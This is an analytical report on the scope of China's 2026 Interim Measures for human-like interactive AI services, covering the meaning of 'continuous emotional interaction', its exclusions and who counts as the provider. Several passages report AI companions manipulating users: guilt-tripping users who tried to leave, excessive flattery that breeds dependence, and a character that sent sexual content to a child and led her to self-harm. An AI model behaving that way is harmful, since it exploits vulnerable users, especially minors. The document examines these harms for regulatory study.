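# Which services China's April 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI cover, and how large that market is

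## What are the April 2026 measures, and why were they written?

The Interim Measures for the Administration of Human-like Interactive AI Services (人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法, "the Measures") are a Chinese national regulation on AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional exchange with the user. Five central bodies issued them jointly on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The lead body is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), which regulates the internet. The other four are the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The Measures have 32 articles, which the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

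The CAC had published a draft on 27 December 2025 (国家网信办, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025) and took comments by email and post until 25 January 2026. The final text followed about eleven weeks later, and companies then had a little over three months to prepare. While the draft was still open for comment, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted that the burden on the industry would depend on whether "emotional interaction" meant only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text refers to "continuous" emotional interaction, and whether a service is covered now depends mostly on that phrase.

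The Measures are a departmental rule (部门规章), as the law professor Zhang Li explains in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), an interview in China's legal daily, 法治日报. Ministries and agencies issue such rules, which rank below the laws of the national legislature and the regulations of the State Council, the central government. China has no statute on AI as such. The regulator therefore had to rely on other laws, as 贾 and 龙 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, observed of the draft in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*. Article 1 of the final text names four of them: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the regulations on protecting minors online. The draft named eight, including the Civil Code.

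The measures have no set end date, although their title calls them "interim". Article 32 gives only a starting date, and China's generative AI measures, also titled "interim", have applied since 2023.

### Companion apps, general assistants and custom characters

Companion apps, such as China's Xingye and Maoxiang, are mainly for conversation with AI characters, who may be friends, partners or figures from fiction. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University's AI governance centre, describes how they work in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). The developer gives a large language model, the type of AI behind today's chatbots, a persona with fixed traits. The system stores what the user has said and uses it in later conversations. Developers also train the model on feedback so that the character's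 personality and emotional tone stay the same from day to day.

A general assistant is a chatbot for questions, writing and other tasks. The most frequent examples in this report are Doubao, Qwen, Yuanbao and DeepSeek. Huang Wenhong, of a Chinese research institute for the electronics and information industry, compares ordinary AI of this kind to a consultant who can chat, write and explain problems. The comparison appears in *热点回应丨AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (崔, 2026), a question-and-answer piece in China's science and technology daily. Users can also tell a general assistant about a bad day, which causes much of the difficulty with the definition.

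A custom character is a chatbot with a fixed name, personality and voice that a user or the platform sets up inside an app. An assistant that helps with spreadsheets can also answer as, say, a strict older brother. Some users published their characters for other people to talk to. Chinese apps call these characters 智能体, often translated as "agent", but the word also covers software that plans and carries out office work. Huang concedes that the industry has no settled understanding of the term. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University whom 崔 also interviewed, traces the regulatory risk to two features, long-term memory and an assigned role. Together, these can sustain an emotional exchange and make users feel they are talking to a real person. Doubao and Qwen both withdrew the custom-character function on the day the Measures took effect.

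### The official reasons

*Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026), published the day the Measures were issued, reports a CAC official's reasons for them. The official said that human-like services had developed rapidly, and so had worries that they might hurt children, endanger users' health or safety, weaken online information security and raise deeper ethical problems. That list does not name emotional dependence, but *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), a state newspaper's report from 15 July, gives it as the leading example of the "deeper" risks. Article 8 of the Measures also forbids providers to flatter users excessively or to induce dependence in ways that damage their real relationships.

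Xin argues that people come to depend on chatbots because the relationship lacks friction. A human friend gets tired, disagrees and has troubles too, while a chatbot is available around the clock and mostly affirms what users say. Users come to trust it and tell it more, which reveals their vulnerabilities and can help the system hold their attention longer. Xin cites research from outside China in which chatbots played on users' guilt when users tried to end a conversation. The same process explains the concern about information security, because users who confide in a character also give intimate data to a chain of companies, from the model's developer to the platform, and sometimes to the character's creator.

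Two cases illustrate the risk to life and health. 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题*, cite a June 2025 report by a national broadcaster's website about a Chinese chat app. A girl told the app that she was 10 years old, and its character kept sending her sexual content and led her to cut her wrist. They also cite the 2024 American lawsuit against Character.AI, a companion service, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had grown attached to one of its characters. 贾 and 龙, relying on press reports, wrote that extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent. That is plausible, although two cases don't show how common such harm is.

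The Carnegie Endowment read the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from controlling what appears online towards preventing psychological harm. The final text supports this reading, though the CAC kept its older content controls alongside the new protections. Article 8 still begins with the familiar list of forbidden content, from subversion and separatism to pornography and rumour, and then covers self-harm, dependence and emotional manipulation.

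### How many children confide in AI?

In this debate, Chinese newspapers most readily cite figures from a survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Its researcher Sun Hongyan and colleagues questioned 8,563 primary and secondary pupils in seven provinces and municipalities. China Daily reports that these included Beijing, Guangdong and Henan and dates the survey to June to August 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *游戏之后，我们要开始担心孩子对AI上瘾吗？* (2026) puts it in July and August.

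The fullest account of the results is *15岁女生因情绪问题就医，反复提到“至关重要的朋友”，竟然是AI？* (2026), published by 人民日报, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Of all pupils, 61.7% had used generative AI. Use was higher among primary pupils (60.0%) than among junior secondary pupils (56.1%). Homework was the most common use (71.0%), but 35.2% chatted with AI or told it private thoughts. Among pupils who used AI, 46.4% said they would turn to it instead of the people around them when something troubled them. And 21.5% chose the answer that they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people.

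The newspaper gives the 21.5% as a share of "children" without saying whether this means all pupils or only those who use AI. The 71.0% who had used AI for homework must be a share of users, since only 61.7% of all pupils had used AI at all. If the 21.5% is also a share of users, it comes to about 13% of the whole sample, or some 1,100 children. If it is a share of all pupils, it comes to some 1,800. The smaller number is more likely, since a child who has never tried AI has little reason to prefer it to people.

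People's Daily does not explain how the researchers chose the schools, and the choice may matter. In a second survey from the same summer, the China National Academy of Educational Sciences questioned more than 320,000 pupils across 31 provinces. In central and western China, 85.6% of pupils had used AI for homework, roughly double the rate that the smaller survey implies, so neither figure is a safe estimate for the whole country.

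The smaller survey also asked about generative AI in general, so its results do not show whether children were confiding in companion apps or in the assistants they use for schoolwork. If it was often the assistants, a rule that covered only companion apps would miss much of what worries Sun.

One therapist's clinical impression is consistent with the survey. Xu Gaoyang of Beijing Anding Hospital told the newspaper that the number of young patients who rely too heavily on chatting with AI had clearly risen in recent years. One of them, a 15-year-old girl, kept mentioning a very important friend, and the doctor learned that the friend was an AI only after repeated questions.

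### Uses that the state encourages

The Measures regulate AI companionship but also support some uses of it. Article 6 encourages providers to expand their services, in an orderly way, in spreading culture, caring for young children, keeping old people company and supporting groups with special needs. Article 3 provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision that differs by type and level of service. The CAC official whose remarks Jiang reported named culture, childcare and elder care as growing applications before discussing the risks.

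In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) trace this support to the 2017 national AI plan, which called for assistants capable of emotional interaction. In 2025 the State Council asked for faster development of AI-native apps, including companion apps. The CAC's draft came barely four months after that year's summer surveys ended, so the government was promoting companion apps and preparing to restrict them at about the same time.

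Qin Ling, who heads research at a Shanghai secondary school, visited more than 20 rural teaching sites to see how AI companion devices worked for children whose parents had left to find jobs elsewhere. The head of one site, in Qinghai, asked Qin whether the AI could be steered so that it did not only say nice things, 人民日报 reports. The regulator likewise wants to keep AI companions but make them flatter users less.

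### What applies to services outside the Measures

A service outside the Measures is still regulated. China has regulated AI one application at a time since 2022, and the rules overlap. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, describes this method to 宋 and 温 as governing by "slices", in which the state picks a specific use, assesses its social risk and writes requirements for that risk. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by three other Han Kun lawyers, 解, 任 and 周, maps the slices as follows.

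| Rules | In force since | Whom or what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Services that use algorithms to generate, push, rank or filter information |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Services that produce synthetic text, speech, music, images or virtual figures, and their technical suppliers |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China |
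| Labels for AI content | September 2025 | Services that generate content, and platforms that spread it |
| Ethics review (trial) | March 2026 | Universities, research institutes, medical bodies and companies that do AI research and development |
| The Measures | July 2026 | Services that offer continuous emotional interaction |

A further set of rules, on digital humans such as virtual presenters and idols, came out as a draft in April 2026.

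The generative AI rules matter most for general assistants. Article 2 of 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) applies to any service that uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A pupil who asks Doubao for help with an equation is therefore using a regulated service, even if the Measures' provisions on emotion do not cover it. The provider must account for the sources of its training data and deal with illegal content. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also assess its security and file it with the authorities. The label rules apply to the answer the pupil receives.

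If the same pupil opens a companion app, the Measures apply in addition to all of these rules. Some articles refer back to the older rules. Article 18 repeats the duty to label AI content and adds that users must know they are dealing with a machine, and Article 26 directs providers to the 2022 algorithm filing system. Under Article 31, a service that touches on health care or finance must also satisfy the regulators of those fields. A service outside the Measures avoids the provisions written to address emotional attachment, such as the ban on virtual partners for minors and the reminder after two hours of continuous use.

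## What does the legal definition say?

Article 2 sets out which services the Measures govern. Its three paragraphs give a definition, examples of emotional interaction, and an exclusion for customer service, study tools and similar products. The exclusion is conditional, which many summaries leave out. The Measures have no glossary, so lawyers must work out the rest of the scope from these paragraphs and the duties in later articles.

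### Five tests in the first paragraph

Under the first paragraph, the Measures apply to a service that meets five conditions. It must use AI, be open to the public and have users in mainland China. It must also imitate a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and style of communication, and provide continuous emotional interaction.

The use of AI is the easiest test to meet. The definition covers any kind of AI technology, while the 2023 rules cover only generative AI, so a companion built on older AI techniques could also qualify. The test excludes chat lines where paid staff play the characters.

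The word "public" (公众) excludes some services that would otherwise fit the definition. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client note from an American law firm, concludes that services for internal use or for research and development would probably fall outside. One example is a new AI companion that a developer tests on its own staff. The measures do not exclude such services explicitly, as the generative AI measures do, so the exclusion depends on the word "public". Article 2 does not require payment or a minimum number of users, so a free app with a few hundred users can qualify. It is less clear whether a companion open only to the residents of one care home serves "the public".

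The next test is where the users are, whatever their nationality. The Chinese text refers to the territory of the People's Republic. Two commentaries on the draft, *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) from the law firm Mayer Brown and *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* from the technology policy website Geopolitechs, take this to mean mainland China. The final text kept the draft's wording on this point. Geopolitechs adds that the rules don't cover products for overseas users, so if a Chinese company offered the same character at home and abroad, the Measures would apply only to the domestic service.

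The Chinese text lists three features that a service imitates and joins them with 和, "and": personality traits, ways of thinking and communication style (人格特征、思维模式和沟通风格). On a plain reading, a service must imitate all three. A navigation app that borrows an actor's voice copies a style of speaking but no personality or way of thinking, so it would not meet the definition. This requirement may rarely matter for chatbots. A language model with an assigned persona shows some character, way of reasoning and manner of speech whenever it answers, so its provider would struggle to argue that one of these was missing.

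Lawyers who have analysed the final text read the three features together. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, holds that the definition requires simulated human traits, continuity and emotional interaction. 段, 王, 洪 and colleagues (2026), four lawyers at Han Kun, identify the same elements in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. They also explain that the Measures deal with how an algorithm interacts with people, while the draft rules on digital humans deal with whose identity it appears under. A covered character therefore does not need to copy a real person. It does not need a face either, and 段 and colleagues suspect that users often invest more feeling in a companion without one because they can imagine it more freely.

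The Chinese draft put only a comma between simulation and emotional interaction, so it could be read more loosely. Mayer Brown's summary joined them with "and/or", which would have covered a service that did only one, such as a shop's chatbot with a cheerful persona. In the final text, the imitated traits describe the emotional interaction service itself, so a service must have both to be covered.

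The last test, continuous emotional interaction, causes most of the difficulty. For Zhang, it depends on whether the core of the service is meant to build and maintain an emotional relationship, not on the AI's voice or personality. 陈姿含 (2026) gives a reason for this definition in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, an essay in the legal daily. Regulators can block, delete or label a finished text, but a series of individually lawful messages can still add up to emotional manipulation. Rules against that have to cover the product's design and how it interacts with users over time.

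Article 2 sets no threshold in days, messages or hours. 董 and 汪, who otherwise welcome the Measures, call the meaning of "emotional interaction" highly abstract and vague. Technical standards might fill the gap, but Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told 郭 in July that work on supporting standards was among the next steps.

### Care, companionship and support

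Under the second paragraph, emotional interaction services "include" emotional care, companionship and support, provided through text, images, audio, video or other forms. Neither the list of services nor the list of media is exhaustive, because 等 ("and the like") follows both. Text-only companions and talking avatars both count as human-like interactive services.

The paragraph does not mention romance or family role-play. But in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, Article 14 bars virtual relatives and partners for minors, then sets conditions for "other" human-like interactive services. The word "other" means that virtual partners fall within the definition, and implies that it also covers services such as an AI friend or listener.

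Zhang reads the second paragraph more narrowly, as stating the purpose a service must have. The verb "include" counts against this reading. A character that teases its user or starts arguments for entertainment gives neither care nor support, yet the exchange can be emotional and last for months.

The examples in the second paragraph do not remove the need for continuity either, because they only illustrate the services defined in the first paragraph, which are continuous. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, a news item for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, omits the word "continuous". It describes the regulated technology as one that simulates a person while providing emotional care, companionship or support, so a reader could wrongly conclude that one comforting reply is enough.

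### The exclusion and its condition

Under the third paragraph, the Measures do not apply to providers of certain services if the service involves no continuous emotional interaction (不涉及持续性的情感互动的). The paragraph lists five kinds of service: customer service, answers to knowledge questions, work assistants, study and education, and scientific research. This list also ends with "and the like".

An educational label does not by itself exempt a product from the Measures. A homework app that explains equations is outside them. But suppose the app adds a study partner that remembers a pupil's quarrel with a friend, asks about it every evening and says how much it missed her. That feature could well meet the definition, even though the app is still educational. Zhang gives a similar case, in which regulators punish the provider of an AI "study companion" because its flattery has made a child emotionally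 dependent. Such a penalty would show other companies that calling a product a study tool does not protect them.

Two news reports, *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (人民日报海外版, 2026) and *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (香港中通社, 2026), restate the condition on the exclusion almost word for word. Duball lists work assistants and tools for education and research among the exempted technologies but omits the condition. *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (董碧辉, 2026), a comment piece in Zhejiang Daily, says the Measures protect and encourage innovation in human-like services for customer support, work and study. However, Article 2 only excludes such services, and Article 6 encourages different uses. Jiang, reporting the CAC's news release, does not mention the exclusion.

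Lawyers and technical experts more often keep the condition about continuous emotional interaction but treat it as a description of the listed services. 段 and colleagues put the exclusion in quotation marks, but their wording merges the list with the condition, making customer service and the other listed services examples of services without continuous emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins presents the list in the same way. Sang Jitao told 崔 that task-based agents fall outside the new rules *because* they involve no such interaction. A company that relied on any of these versions might assume that a work assistant can never involve continuous emotional interaction, but Article 2 excludes a work assistant only if that particular product doesn't. Sang seems aware of the difficulty, since he also called for a clearer distinction between task agents and companion agents in the same answer.

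郭 makes the opposite mistake by opening a description of human-like interactive services with customer service, as if it were a standard example, when an ordinary customer-service bot is not a human-like interactive service.

The third paragraph does not exempt the five categories outright, because the drafters added a condition after the list. Read this way, the paragraph doesn't change the scope, since a service without continuous emotional interaction already fails the last test in the first paragraph, whatever its label. Lawyers usually resist readings that make a clause redundant, which is probably the best argument for an outright exemption, but such an exemption would not have needed the condition. The paragraph is still useful in practice, because companies and provincial officials can infer from it that the measures are not aimed at ordinary versions of these products.

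Article 2 sets a low threshold for losing the exclusion. A service need only "involve" continuous emotional interaction, even if that is not its main purpose. American state laws on companion chatbots take a different approach, as 董 and 汪 describe them. New York excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. California excludes video game characters if their replies relate only to the game and avoid high-risk subjects such as self-harm.

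董 and 汪 want China to move in that direction. Their redraft of Article 2 would cover a service only if its main function or characteristic were building, maintaining or strengthening a lasting emotional relationship. It would list typical cases, including AI pets, virtual idols that form lasting bonds with users, and non-medical emotional counselling. It would expressly exclude auxiliary tools for tasks such as answering government enquiries or explaining lessons. The proposal does not discuss the exclusion already in Article 2, but it would change the result in some cases. For example, a homework app with a small companion feature would have a good argument that it is not covered under their text, but a much weaker one under the present text.

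Zhang believes the Measures already give more weight to the provider's intention and the product's main function than to what users do with it. Officials may well apply them that way. But Article 22 requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment when it launches a human-like interactive service or adds related functions, and Latham & Watkins takes this to include functions added to existing services. If that is right, a single feature can create duties for the provider even when the rest of the app is a tool.

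### What changed from the draft

The table compares the final text with 国家网信办's draft of December 2025.

| Point | Draft | Final text | Effect on the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | "Emotional interaction" | "Continuous emotional interaction" | Narrower: one emotional exchange is not enough |
| Whom the AI imitates | A "human" (人类) | A "natural person" (自然人) | Little or none |
| What the rules apply to | Products or services | Services | Probably small |
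| Examples of emotional interaction | None | Emotional care, companionship, support | Clearer, but no wider |
| Exclusions | None | Five kinds of service and the like, if they involve no continuous emotional interaction | Confirms the limit without a blanket exemption |
| Meaning of "provider" | Organisations and individuals that use AI to provide the service | No definition | Uncertain |

The word "continuous" in the final text makes the largest difference. Under the draft, a bank's chatbot that offered condolences to a widow before closing her husband's account arguably engaged in emotional interaction. 段 and colleagues regard continuity as the key distinction. They say that a one-off conversation with a customer-service bot falls outside the measures and that the regulator is targeting long-term emotional companionship.

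"Natural person" is the ordinary term in Chinese law for an individual human, as opposed to a company or other legal entity. It is more precise than "human", but it is hard to think of a companion app that would imitate a "human" and not a "natural person". Under either wording, it is unclear whether a talking cartoon cat with a human personality would count. Geopolitechs interpreted the draft as covering virtual pets only if they offered ongoing, emotionally oriented interaction and not just companionship. That distinction is harder to draw in the final text, which names companionship as an example.

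The removal of "products" from the definition could matter to companies that sell toys or robots, which might argue that they sell an object and provide no service. That argument would be weak where the toy depends on an online model to talk, because the child uses a service every time the toy answers. 董 and 汪 would put "products" back into the definition, which would settle the question.

The lawyers 贾 and 龙 had asked whether purely educational or popular-science conversation was outside the draft rules. The new exclusion exempts it, as long as it involves no continuous emotional interaction. Geopolitechs had asked about general chatbots and about AI tutors for spoken languages, and suggested that the answer for tutors might depend on their purpose, design and depth of relationship with the user. The final text adopted none of these factors. A language tutor now falls under a named category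 in the exclusion, education, but is exempt only if it also avoids continuous emotional interaction.

The final text also dropped a sentence that gave other laws and administrative regulations precedence over the definition. This changes little, because these outrank a departmental rule anyway.

### Do the Measures reach foreign providers?

Article 2 specifies where the users must be, but not where the company must be. 贾 and 龙 wrote that the draft did not limit providers to Chinese entities and that its wording could cover a service supplied into China from abroad. Latham & Watkins, writing about the final text, considers it unlikely that the Measures extend to offshore providers because, unlike the generative AI measures, they do not expressly apply to foreign providers.

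The two readings are of different versions of the measures, but the relevant wording is the same in both. The text's silence on foreign companies is also weak evidence that they are excluded, because the existing wording fits them. For example, a Singapore company that runs a companion app for users in Shanghai offers a service to the public in China.

Some of the duties do seem to assume that the provider has a base in China, which supports Latham & Watkins's reading. In シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, Article 22 requires a provider to send its safety assessment to the cyberspace office of the province where it is located, but a company with no Chinese office has no such province. Article 29 of the same translation lets officials summon the provider's legal representative or main responsible person. The drafters may simply have had domestic companies in mind and given little thought to others.

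In practice, app stores may determine whether many foreign apps have to comply. Article 25 requires distribution platforms to check whether apps offering human-like interactive services have completed their safety assessments and filings, and to reject, suspend or remove those that break the rules. The article makes no exception for foreign developers, so a store could reject a foreign companion app that lacked an assessment or filing, even if its developer had a reasonable argument that the Measures did not apply to it. A service that people reach through a website would avoid that check. Latham & Watkins advises all entities that serve or plan to serve users in China to assess whether the Measures apply to them.

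### Who is the provider?

One company may train the language model behind an AI character, another may run the app, and a user may write the character's name, history and manner of speaking. Nearly all the duties in the Measures fall on the "provider", a term the final text does not define.

董 and 汪 point out that the draft's definition did not make clear whether "providing" included supplying a model or technical interface to another company's app. The final text removed the definition without resolving the question.

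The company that runs the app is most clearly the provider. The Measures require the provider to sign a service agreement with users, identify minors, display reminders, let people leave a conversation easily and handle complaints. Only the app's operator can do most of these things. A company that trains its own model and runs the app is the provider on any reading of the definition.

It is harder to tell whether the measures cover a separate model supplier. Article 11 sets rules for training data, including data for pre-training, the first and largest stage in building a model. 董 and 汪 think this may refer to suppliers further up the chain. But Article 11 applies to providers when they train models, so it may bind only app operators that do their own training. Article 2 concerns services offered to the public, and a model supplier's customer is usually another business. On balance, the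 text suggests that the measures don't cover a separate supplier, but not clearly enough to rule out a claim against one.

To remove the doubt, 董 and 汪 propose dividing providers into direct and indirect ones. A supplier of a general-purpose model that could not foresee its use in a companion app would have only general duties, such as lawful training and basic security. A supplier that knew or should have known of that use, and kept supplying the model without reasonable limits, would owe a duty of care and be liable for its own fault. Suppliers would also have to forbid emotional manipulation in their contracts, monitor their interfaces for high-risk use and cut off dangerous apps where necessary.

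A user who writes a character might have counted as a provider under the draft, which mentioned individuals. The draft also banned certain activities for people who "provide and use" these services, so Mayer Brown described the bans as binding on users too. In the final text, the bans in Article 8 apply only to providing the services. Both changes move responsibility away from the user. Someone who publishes a character for strangers does in a sense offer something to the public, but cannot check ages or send reminders after two hours.

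Among the experts 崔 interviewed, Sang said the new rules make platforms responsible for safety, and Huang Wenhong expected platforms to review custom characters more strictly before publication.

Other Chinese rules divide responsibility among more parties than the Measures do. Under the deep synthesis rules, as 解, 任 and 周 note, technical suppliers must file their algorithms, just as service providers must, if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The draft rules on digital humans distinguish technical supporters, service providers, service users and distribution platforms. Under that draft, 段 and colleagues explain, service users share the provider's responsibility for disclosing that the figure is artificial, reviewing content and responding to emergencies. Among businesses in the chain, the Measures give duties only to service providers and app stores. If a user has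 written a companion that runs on someone else's model, regulators are therefore most likely to hold the company running the app responsible.

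## When does a conversation become continuous emotional interaction?

The company that runs an app has to decide whether its service involves "continuous emotional interaction", and Article 2 sets no threshold in messages, minutes or days. Almost five months after the Measures took effect, no known guidance from the CAC, a standards body or a provincial office defines the phrase.

Some official work comes close to answering this question. On 26 June the Shanghai cyberspace office published a statement on stronger guidance for local human-like services. 南方都市报's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) describes it as a response to press reports of sham modes for minors, failed identity checks and harmful content, which concern how services operate, not which services the measures cover. On 2 December the industry ministry announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots.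 The standard would limit "excessive" emotional companionship and require a single control that switches off a robot's emotional mode, according to 新华社's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). But this is only a proposal to write a standard, it applies only to robots, and the report gives no measure of "excessive".

Only one mandatory national standard bears on human-like services, and it covers labels for AI content, according to Ma Yufei, a postdoctoral researcher at Renmin University's law school, in 法治日报 on 26 November. The others are voluntary. Ma said that separate sets of standards cover emotion-sensing technology, labels, data security and recommendation algorithms, but none combines these areas for AI companions.

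Ma also explains why a numerical threshold would be hard to set, using the ban on excessive flattery as the example. Engineers can count a user's hours, the exchanges in a day, the share of emotional words or the share of use at night, but these are only indirect signs and can't show whether a service flatters too much. Counting would work no better for defining continuous emotional interaction. A novelist may spend four hours a night with a writing tool without any emotional exchange, while a widower may send an AI companion only six messages a week but use them all to talk emotionally about his wife.

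### What makes an interaction "continuous"?

Translators differ over the adjective 持续性. Latham & Watkins uses "ongoing", while *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, uses "sustained". Both are a little clearer than "continuous", which can suggest something without a break.

The Chinese wording in Article 2 probably doesn't require an unbroken session. The draft of the Measures included a reminder to pause after two hours of use. Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), which compares the Chinese draft with American state laws, describes that use with a different word from the one in Article 2, 连续, which normally means one thing straight after another. The drafters could have used 连续 in Article 2 if they had meant an unbroken session. So ten minutes every evening for a year can be continuous, and a single five-hour evening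 perhaps is not. A company also can't treat two hours as the threshold for coverage, since the reminder applies only to services that are already covered.

Zhang Linghan, who heads the AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, considers continuity the deciding test. Zhang told 南方都市报 that it separates AI characters that offer companionship from those that do productive work, and that tools for finding information or writing documents are outside the Measures. But Zhang says a company breaks the rules if it quietly adds "emotional memory" to a work tool and the conversations turn into companionship.

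That last step omits a condition. A service that comes within the definition breaks the rules only if it runs without meeting the safety assessment, reminder and other duties that then apply. But Zhang does recognise that the same product can be outside the Measures in January and inside them in June. How much it has to change before it is covered remains unclear. Zhang sees a similar gap in the duties, where companies have no quantified standard for when an AI "induces addiction" or when a user's mood calls for a human to step in.

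Sang Jitao's two features, long-term memory and an assigned role, are more concrete, because an engineer can check whether a product has them. Yet Sang also told Cui that AI agents in general have long-term memory, and use it to track past conversations, a user's preferences and the progress of long tasks. Memory alone therefore can't mark the boundary, since an accounting assistant that remembers last quarter's figures has continuity but no emotion. The assigned role matters more, or else what the memory contains, since remembering that the user's mother is ill is different from remembering the layout of an invoice.

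陈姿含's point in 法治日报 that lawful messages can add up to manipulation is also a reason to require continuity. Ma makes the related point that memory lets a system collect a person's preferences, secrets and emotional weak spots, which it can use to manipulate them. If accumulation is the danger, "continuous" should mean that earlier exchanges shape later ones. This is probably the most useful working definition, and it explains why a bot that starts afresh each time is less worrying than one that remembers, even if people use both every day.

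### What makes it "emotional"?

Xue Jun doubts that the boundary can be drawn clearly. In the interview with 宋 and 温, Xue asked how far an exchange has to go before it counts as emotional interaction, given that people understand "emotion" differently. Just Security also calls the phrase murky and observes that the Measures leave much of the judgement to providers.

Discussing an emotional subject is not enough to make a conversation continuous emotional interaction, because a law firm's chatbot can discuss divorce at length by listing the documents a client needs. The user's state of mind is not enough either, or every refund bot that handles a complaint from an angry customer would qualify. Sympathetic wording doesn't settle the question, since "I'm sorry to hear that" is routine politeness in customer service. Xin describes a chatbot's warmth as output fitted to the user and not as true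 empathy, so requiring real feeling on both sides would leave the Measures with nothing to govern.

The examples in Article 2 (care, companionship and support) describe what the exchange does for the user. Ma adds that the effect of an emotional response depends on its strength, frequency and timing. A reasonable reading is that an interaction is emotional when the service responds to the user's feelings for their own sake, rather than only as background to a task. Applying this still takes judgement, because someone who asks for help with a resignation letter may want the letter, reassurance, or both.

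### What would Dong and Wang change?

In the Sun Yat-sen University journal article cited earlier, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin of Xiamen University propose a more detailed answer. They find "emotional interaction" too vague and contrast it with what they call functional interaction, in which a person talks to a system to get information, settle some business or learn something. Functional interaction also involves dialogue and instant replies, so the two can look alike from the outside. If regulators fail to distinguish them, low-risk services will bear needless costs, and officials will have less time for the products that foster dependence.

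In their view the tone of a single exchange matters little. Regulators should look for a stable emotional relationship, and 董 and 汪 offer four signs of one:

- The system has many connected exchanges with the same user, and not just one-off replies to tasks.
- It adapts its replies to that user's history or preferences.
- Its replies go beyond the task, into soothing the user, keeping up the relationship or providing company.
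- Its main function is to build or strengthen something like a human relationship.

A service does not need to show all four. They are offered to help identify continuous emotional interaction, and in the hope that a future version of the definition will draw on them.

Their redraft of Article 2 combines a general clause, based on a service's main function or characteristic, with lists of typical cases and exclusions. Besides the cases already mentioned, the typical cases include products that simulate a particular social relationship, such as one with a relative, teacher or colleague, and, as a catch-all, any other service whose main function is a lasting emotional relationship. The exclusions include game characters that stay within the game and research systems closed to the public.

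Such a list would settle some cases but help much less with harder ones. If the text named AI pets, no one would need to argue about whether a talking cat imitates a "natural person". But an AI teacher that explains fractions would fit both the list, which includes simulated teacher-pupil relationships, and the exclusions, which include explaining lessons. A virtual idol is on the list only if it can form a lasting emotional bond with users, so the list would leave open when its conversations become continuous emotional interaction.

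Whether the measures cover a product on neither list would depend on the general clause, and therefore on how "main" is interpreted. Suppose that a tenth of an assistant's users treat it as a friend and account for half of the hours spent on it. Companionship is then a minor function by number of users but a major one by time. Going by the company's own description of the product might lead to a third answer, and 董 and 汪 offer no way to choose among the three.

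Their split between direct and indirect providers works better because it follows who controls the relationship with users. A direct provider designs the interface, deals with users and earns money from the time they spend or the features they buy. An indirect provider is a supplier, whose liability would depend on what it knew and could control.

A model supplier may see a persona and some recent messages in each request. But the company running the app usually makes the decisions that turn separate replies into a continuous relationship: what a character remembers, how long it remembers it and whether it writes to the user first.

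董 and 汪 would also have providers assess users' age, mental condition and digital skills before giving them access to features such as a custom romantic partner. This assessment would come after the product had been classified, so a user's vulnerability would affect the level of protection but not whether the service is covered.

### Design, capability and use

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what a company designed a product for, what the product can do, and how people use it. The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows.

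A company sells a writing assistant for letters and reports. It has no name or assigned role, but it remembers earlier sessions. In March a woman uses it to draft a letter to her husband's lawyer. By May she talks to it every night about the divorce. It replies with sympathy and recalls what she has told it about the children. She still uses it to draft about one letter a week.

Under a design test, the Measures do not cover the assistant. An official would look at the company's instructions to the model, the behaviour it rewarded in training, its notifications and its advertising, and would find a writing tool. The best support for this test in Article 2 is the verb "provide" (提供), which implies that the company offers emotional interaction rather than merely hosting it. Care, companionship and support also read naturally as things a service sets out to give. 陈姿含's argument that rules must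 reach a product's design also supports this test. 段 and colleagues argue that an AI stops being a neutral tool once its makers design it to respond to users' emotional needs over a long period.

Companies write their own descriptions of their products, which weakens this test. Another provision also forbids providers to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of their service, as 香港中通社 reports. The drafters could evidently write about goals when they wanted to, but Article 2 does not mention them. A design test is therefore more convincing if officials infer the design from a product's features and give little weight to the company's stated intentions.

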